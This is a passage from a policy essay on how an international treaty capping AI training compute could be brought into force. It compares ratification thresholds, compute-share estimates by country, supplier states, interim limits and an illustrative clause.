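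*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* needs more members to function. Two-thirds of its 15-seat council must be present, so the treaty would need at least ten parties before anyone could approve an inspection. Five of the seats are for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and if all five stayed out, all ten elected members would have to attend every meeting. The default rule would be much more harmful here, because many states would probably negotiate the text. MIRI's writers describe themselves in the introduction as "not well-versed in international law" and expect governments to redraft the treaty, so the missing clause is probably an oversight.

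The start date would matter a great deal under either draft, because both treat old and new models differently. A company could keep running a large model trained before the treaty took effect, and could train it further with up to 10²³ operations, but training the same model from scratch after that date would be illegal. If companies knew about a waiting period in advance, they would therefore have an incentive to train large models before it ended. At half their rated speed, 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days, so a 60-day wait like Miotti's would leave time for two such runs. Miotti's draft removes this incentive by also banning the use of existing models. Governments could instead apply the training limit provisionally from the day they sign.

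Inspectors would need time to prepare, however. Scher and colleagues want monitoring to begin on the first day at every site with more than 10,000 H100s or their equivalent, and by the tenth day at sites with more than 1,000. Governments could do that only if they had already located the sites and trained their staff. The plan allows two years to find the smallest groups of chips that the treaty covers, although Article V gives parties 120 days to declare all of them.

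Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but few governments recognise it as a state, so it probably could not deposit a ratification that counted toward entry into force. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear facilities, which the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Drafters who wanted Taiwan's chip factories covered from the start could make such an agreement a second condition for entry into force, much as the Food Aid Convention's entry into force depended on a companion treaty on grain.

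### Starting with a modest convention

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023, including a treaty by Tolga Bilge and one by the campaign group PauseAI. The review has no heading for entry into force, although PauseAI does give an order of priority for members, with the United States and China first and the EU next. The proposals differ widely on how much computing to allow without special oversight. According to the review, the limit is 10²¹ operations in Miotti's proposal, 10²³ in Bilge's and 10²⁵ in PauseAI's.

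Two researchers in the review, José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, recommend a framework convention, which sets out broad duties and leaves specific ones to later protocols. Each protocol can then have its own entry-into-force clause. The UN climate convention needed ratification by any 50 states and entered into force less than two years after it opened for signature. The Kyoto Protocol, which also required ratifying states to account for a minimum share of emissions, took more than seven years from adoption. An AI convention could likewise require few ratifications and cover hotlines and reporting, while a later protocol on training limits could name the states that must join before it takes effect.

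The protocol may never follow the convention. Villalobos and Maas would reduce this risk by listing the planned protocols in the convention, with timelines for negotiating them. Scher and colleagues sketch a similar progression for the United States and China, from joint declarations to exchanges of information and then to binding limits. Their stages have no legal thresholds, so each would begin only when the two governments agreed to it.

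Governments may soon have to agree on an entry-into-force clause for rules on autonomous weapons, one military use of AI. On 21 November 2026, at a UN conference in Geneva, they agreed to begin developing these rules (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. If it becomes a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, it will enter into force six months after 20 states accept it, whether or not they include the main makers of these weapons. A separate treaty would need its own clause.

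### When danger is the trigger

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would make a pause conditional on the risk from AI rather than on the number of member states. Developers above a computing limit would have to pass audits by a network of national AI safety institutes, which could order a pause if they judged the risks unacceptable. The treaty would have to be in force before the institutes could act, so it would still need an entry-into-force clause. The duty to pause would begin later, like the complaint procedures in some human rights treaties, but those procedures depend on further acceptances by states.

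This could make ratification easier. A government that doubts the danger expects never to have to pause, so it can join the same treaty as a government that fears the danger. The two will disagree again when somebody has to decide whether the condition is met.

The tests available for that decision are weak. Scholefield and colleagues note that changing the prompts can change a test's results, and that Britain's institute has said such tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since it may answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti would design tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help.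 Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to show that their systems are safe, so development would stop when the evidence is unclear, whereas under Righetti's approach it would continue.

A trigger that depends on testing finished models could also come too late. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous.

A danger trigger also does not solve the membership problem. A pause would bind only developers in countries that had joined the treaty, so a government would hesitate to enforce one while a rival outside the treaty continued development. Scholefield and colleagues list safety institutes in seven jurisdictions, including the United States and the EU. China had no official institute when they wrote, though five Chinese institutions together did similar work. Some institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests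 only on models developed at home, so each government would have to trust the others' results.

Drafters could require both conditions, so that the duty to pause began only once the institutes had found a serious danger and the United States and China were both parties. That would protect each country from pausing alone, but the pause would not start if either condition was unmet.

### Company pledges that depend on rivals

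Some AI companies have offered to slow down if their rivals do. Such an offer resembles an entry-into-force clause that requires every competitor to join, but there is no agreed list of competitors and no depositary to confirm that they have joined. Each company can therefore keep waiting for the others, like the holdouts from the test ban. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a related promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, but left the details to case-by-case agreements.

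Written terms would make these offers more useful, but competitors that agree to limit their output risk breaking antitrust law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work could go ahead without one.

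A treaty would largely avoid this problem, because companies that obey a legal limit do not have to agree on one among themselves. It would also bind companies that had never offered to slow down, if they were in a state that had joined.

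## Writing and testing a clause for an AI restriction treaty

Suppose governments draft a treaty that caps the training of general-purpose AI, models that can do many kinds of work, at 10²⁴ operations, the limit Miotti and MIRI both chose. Developers may still build narrow tools, such as a model that predicts protein shapes. The drafters need a clause that specifies which states must ratify before the cap binds anyone.

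If the clause uses shares of computing power, it has to count every AI chip, including those now running narrow tools, because the same chip can train a protein model one week and a chatbot the next. The drafters therefore need to estimate which countries have the chips.

### Which countries have the compute

In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China had 15 per cent, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. On those figures, a clause requiring 55 per cent of the world's compute would let the treaty enter into force without China. China could block it by staying out only if the threshold were above 85 per cent.

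Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, from October 2026, based on customs records and domestic chip production. Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States, about 10 per cent in China (including chips China makes itself), and the other 18 per cent elsewhere. On these figures, China could block the treaty by staying out only if the clause required the participating states to hold more than about 90 per cent of AI compute.

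The 15 and 10 per cent estimates use different data, so the drop doesn't mean that China lost a third of its share in 17 months. The earlier estimate relied on identifying individual clusters, which is difficult in China. The Federal Reserve (2026), using similar data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

Counting by owner gives similar results. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's ownership data to estimate China's share at around 11 per cent, but it measures compute in gigawatts of electricity, which overstates the share of countries with less efficient chips.

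Smuggling is the largest source of doubt. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total, which implies about 1.3 million from other sources. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. On these numbers, China could hold about 9 to 17 per cent of the world's stock.

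| Estimate | United States | China | China can block if the bar is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | 85% |
| Chips by location, October 2026 | 72% | About 10% | 90% |
| Chips by owner | At least 71% | About 11% (by power use) | 89% |
| Low smuggling estimate | – | About 9% | 91% |
| High smuggling estimate | – | About 17% | 83% |

### Four clauses against the figures

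The table below applies the October 2026 shares to four kinds of clause, with the share clause set at two different thresholds. The combined clause names the United States and China and requires at least 15 ratifications in all, including states that hold half of the compute outside those two countries.

| Clause | Who can block alone | Compute that can stay outside | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
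| Any two ratifications | Nobody | Nearly all | Two small states start the treaty and run its first review |
| United States and China by name | Either of them | 18% | Train models in a third country |
| 55% of compute | United States | 28%, including all of China's | Stay out while a rival is bound |
| 90% of compute | United States, and China if it has more than 10% | 10% | Dispute or distort the figures |
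| Names, share and count | United States or China | 9% | Hold out as a group of host countries |

Two countries with no AI chips could bring a treaty like Miotti's into force. Miotti's treaty requires the parties to review the cap one year after it takes effect and at least annually after that, so the first two parties could hold the first review before any country with a leading AI company had joined. A larger state that joined later might then have to accept their decisions or reopen them.

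Requiring ratification by both the United States and China protects each from being bound without the other, but it also gives each a veto over the treaty's entry into force, which it may want to use. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue in *The Compute Coalition* (2026) that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. An American government that accepted this argument would have little reason to ratify quickly. Even if both countries joined, the treaty could take effect without states such as France, whose leading developer publishes its models.

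The 55 per cent clause has the same effect as one that names only the United States. The other countries together have 28 per cent, so they can't bring the treaty into force without it. The United States could meet the requirement by itself, so the clause would also need to set a minimum number of states. China could stay out while the treaty bound the United States. The United States would foresee this and delay ratification until China was ready, so the treaty would still depend on both governments.

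If the threshold is raised to 90 per cent, any state with more than 10 per cent can block the treaty alone, and China's share is very close to that. A share just under 10 per cent would be hardly better for the treaty. If China had 9.5 per cent and refused to join, any other state with more than half a percentage point could block it. Half a point is about 85,000 H100-equivalents, which a single large data centre can hold.

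The data could not settle such a close case. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. China could claim a larger share by declaring smuggled chips, but it would have to admit having them. Other estimates of the smuggling use different units. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips in two years, and *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips.

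The combined clause mostly avoids this dispute. It names China, so China has a veto whatever its share of compute. A state the clause does not name would need more than 9 per cent of world compute to block the treaty alone, and no such state is likely to have that much. Europe 2031 expects all of Europe to have only about 5 per cent in 2031. A group of host countries could still hold out together for money or access to chips. Requiring 15 states to ratify adds legitimacy but little safety, because most of them could be small states with no chips.

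### What a small percentage leaves out

A small share of the world's compute can still be a lot of chips. Nine per cent of Stanford HAI's world total is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. With about 100,000, a developer could finish a training run a hundred times the size of the cap in 23 days. Even if a clause required 99 per cent of the world's compute, the missing 1 per cent would be 171,000 H100-equivalents, enough to finish that run in two weeks if one developer controlled them all.

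Outsiders can also do more with the same chips as training becomes more efficient, and their share doesn't reflect that gain. A share clause can keep a treaty from taking effect without its main members, but drafters can't rely on it to keep every dangerous developer inside the treaty.

They also need to decide what happens if an outsider uses the gap. Finke suggests that a non-member's realistic chance of overtaking the members might count as a fundamental change of circumstances, which is a reason to leave a treaty under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. But that article covers only changes the parties did not foresee. Negotiators who had discussed this danger could hardly call it unforeseen, so the treaty needs its own rule.

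### Location, ownership and rental

A chip can be in one country, belong to a company from a second and be used by a developer from a third. The Decoder reported that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had secured access to a cluster of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Malaysia. Malaysia had required permits since July 2025 to move advanced American chips onward, but ByteDance did not need to move the cluster. A count by location would assign the cluster to Malaysia, even while a Chinese developer used it.

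This kind of gap is common. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a supercomputer's location doesn't necessarily determine who uses it, since many are available through cloud services.

A government also needs some legal or practical control over the chips. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, compare the activities of a country's companies with the activities on its territory. Swiss companies hold nine of the positions they record in the AI supply chain, but only one is on Swiss territory. Vietnam has four positions on its territory, and its own firms hold one. Liu and Turobov point out that neither a company's nationality nor an activity's location is enough on its own to establish government control.

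Location is probably the better basis for the table. The host government can send inspectors to a data centre or cut off its power, and customs records give some evidence of where chips went. Ownership figures leave out smuggled chips, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* explains. Counting by user is impractical because a cloud company can rent the same chips to a different customer every day.

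Rental is easier to handle through the treaty's duties than through its entry-into-force clause. Each party could forbid anyone from exceeding the cap within its territory and forbid its own companies from exceeding it anywhere. If China and Malaysia both joined, ByteDance would face the same limit in either country. If only China joined, it would have to enforce the limit on ByteDance in Malaysia without help from Malaysian inspectors.

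A bill in the US Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, takes a similar approach to export controls. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the bill would treat remote access to chips as an export and, once regulators issued rules, require cloud companies to check who their customers are. It covers data centres both abroad and in the United States, since restricting only those abroad would encourage Chinese firms to rent from American ones.

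Some foreign uses of chips matter more than others. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick 2026) describes how American chips help Chinese models spread, but running a finished model would not breach a cap on training. According to Epoch AI, most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. A country with many chips may therefore have no company training leading models, even if a country with far fewer chips does.

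### New data centres and old tables

Any table of shares would soon be out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that new computing capacity is doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grows at the same rate, about 60 per cent of the world's AI compute a year from now will be on chips not yet installed. If ratification took 20 months, as it did for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the table would cover about a fifth of the compute in use when the treaty entered into force.

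New data centres in the Gulf will change the figures, though probably not enough to give any Gulf state a veto. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Europe 2031 projects that Europe will have 21 gigawatts in 2031, or 5 per cent of the world total, which implies a total of about 420 gigawatts. The Abu Dhabi campus would be a little over 1 per cent of that. This share could not block any of the clauses on its own, but it could block a 90 per cent clause if China's refusal had already used up most of the 10 per cent margin.

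The Emirates also depend on American chips. According to The Decoder, the US government made the Emirati company G42 sell its stakes in Chinese firms in 2024. G42 would otherwise have lost its supply of Nvidia chips and a planned $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. Washington could use similar pressure to get the Emirates to ratify. The plans to build data centres are uncertain, however. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly attract attention from adversaries.

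American export policy could also change China's legal position. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, which makes China's best-known AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei's chips were all that China added over the next year, China's share of compute would fall from 10 to about 6 per cent. Under a 90 per cent clause with regularly updated shares, Washington could therefore, just by tightening export controls, take away China's ability to block the treaty. China would be unlikely to accept such a clause.

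### States that make the chips

A clause based on compute gives little weight to some of the countries whose participation would matter most to a cap. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make most of the memory used with those chips. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to about 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028.

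If the treaty started without these countries, an outsider could buy from them the chips or chip-making equipment that the parties refused to sell. But requiring all of them to ratify would give each one a veto over the treaty's entry into force. The IAEA's Statute, which required ratification by any three of five leading nuclear countries, is a better model. The clause could require ratification by any two of Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea.

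The extra condition would only slightly lower the treaty's chance of entering into force if these governments were willing to ratify. Suppose each government decides independently, and the United States and China each have a 70 per cent chance of ratifying. Both would then ratify 49 per cent of the time. If each of the three suppliers had a 90 per cent chance, requiring any two of them would lower the overall chance to 48 per cent, and requiring all three would lower it to 36 per cent.

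The treaty could probably work at first without the third. A new chip factory takes years to build, so the parties would have time to bring in a missing machine supplier. Bringing in a missing memory supplier would be more urgent, because that supplier could sell to outsiders immediately. South Korea may therefore deserve a separate place on the list if its government is ready to ratify.

Taiwan is harder because it probably could not deposit a ratification that counted. American companies, mainly Nvidia, Google and Amazon, supply most of the world's AI compute, so the United States could require them to report where their TSMC-made chips go. A separate arrangement for inspecting Taiwan's factories could follow. If entry into force depended on that arrangement, a dispute over Taiwan's status could also stop the treaty.

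### How much AI changes while governments ratify

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates that the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months (METR 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need, and rates a model by the length at which it succeeds half the time. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. The table projects the trend from 27 hours over the time that earlier treaties took from signature to entry into force.

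| If the treaty took as long as | Time | Growth in task length | Length reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | About 2 months | 1.5 times | 41 hours |
| Paris Agreement | About 6½ months | 3.5 times | 93 hours |
| Successor to the Trans-Pacific Partnership | Just under 10 months | 6.5 times | 177 hours |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 20 months | 48 times | 1,300 hours |

The last figure is about eight months of full-time work. METR's tasks are largely about software, and the trend may not last that long, so the table is only a rough guide. It also leaves out the time governments need to negotiate the text, which was more than two and a half years for the test ban.

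A long wait would also weaken the cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given capability falls by two-thirds a year. At that rate, it would fall to about a sixth over 20 months. A cap of 10²⁴ operations would then allow a model as capable as one that takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train today, slightly more than OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b. Miotti's first review would come only after another year.

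The text could correct for this in advance by halving the cap for every eight months of delay, which is close to the estimated rate of improvement. Governments would know about this adjustment when they ratified, so they would not need new domestic approval. But a state that wanted a stricter cap could get one by waiting.

### An interim limit and a deadline

Governments could provisionally apply a looser limit while they ratify the treaty. A limit of 10²⁵ operations would be easier to check than the final cap, because a developer would need about 10,000 H100s to reach it in 23 days. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to cover sites of that size first. The United States and China should start applying the limit at the same time, because if one started earlier, companies in the other would gain an advantage.

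The interim limit should also expire. GATT showed that governments may stop trying to ratify an agreement that already works provisionally, and a loose interim limit would still allow training runs at ten times the final cap. Finke points out, however, that AI developers who expect the limit to end could prepare to expand as soon as it does. A year would cover a fast ratification, and governments that needed longer would have to renew the limit publicly.

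The clause also needs a deadline for meeting its conditions. Nine months is ambitious but close to the time the Paris Agreement and the successor to the Trans-Pacific Partnership took to enter into force. If the deadline passes, the states that have ratified could lower the required share or count, but they should not be able to drop the requirement that the United States and China join. Gerber and colleagues found that players were less willing to join when they expected a second chance. Under this rule, only smaller states would have that reason to wait, because the treaty could never take effect without the United States and China.

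An update to the table should require a large majority and should not undo a condition that states have already met. Otherwise a government could build a data centre, gain a larger share and reopen a treaty that was about to enter into force. Technology that verifies a chip's location might eventually make the figures more reliable, but a state with smuggled chips would have little reason to install it.

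### An illustrative clause

The clause below is illustrative and does not come from any treaty or draft. A lawyer would need to define its terms.

1. The treaty enters into force 30 days after states have met all of these conditions:
   - The United States and China have ratified.
   - At least two of Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea have ratified.
   - States with at least half of the AI compute located outside the United States and China have ratified.
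   - At least 15 states have ratified in all.
2. Acceptance, approval and accession count as ratification.
3. An annex gives each state's compute and names the source of the figures. The states that have ratified update it every six months by a two-thirds majority. An update cannot undo a condition that states have already met.
4. Once the United States and China have both signed, every signatory keeps general-purpose training runs below 10²⁵ operations and declares all sites with more than 10,000 H100s or their equivalent. A signatory may end these duties for itself on 90 days' notice. They expire after 12 months, unless the treaty enters into force sooner or the signatories renew them.
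5. If the treaty is not in force nine months after it opens for signature, the states that have ratified meet within 30 days. By a two-thirds majority, they may relax any condition except the first. A state that disagrees may withdraw its ratification.
6. The cap on training is 10²⁴ operations. It falls by half for every full eight months between the treaty's opening for signature and its entry into force.

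Either the United States or China could block this treaty forever, and no wording could change that without exposing one of them to the risk of being bound alone. If one refuses, the interim limit expires and governments have to decide whether a more modest agreement is worth having. Any two of the three supplier countries could also delay the treaty by refusing together, but only until the meeting in paragraph 5.

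### Signs that a clause will fail

Drafters can check a clause for these problems before they adopt it. Some become visible only during ratification.

- A required government has already said it will not join, as India had in 1996, or lacks the votes to ratify at home.
- One likely refusal would give several other states a veto.
- A change within the range of published estimates would create or remove a veto, as with China under the 90 per cent clause.
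- States that train no large models could bring the treaty into force by themselves.
- A major power could find itself bound before its main rival.
- The clause counts chips by location, but the treaty lets companies avoid the cap by renting chips abroad.
- Nobody can update the list or the table until the treaty is in force.
- Developers have time to complete a very large training run between signature and entry into force, with no interim limit to stop them.
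- Holdouts begin to give one another's absence as their reason for waiting.
- Governments renew the interim limit repeatedly while ratifications stop.
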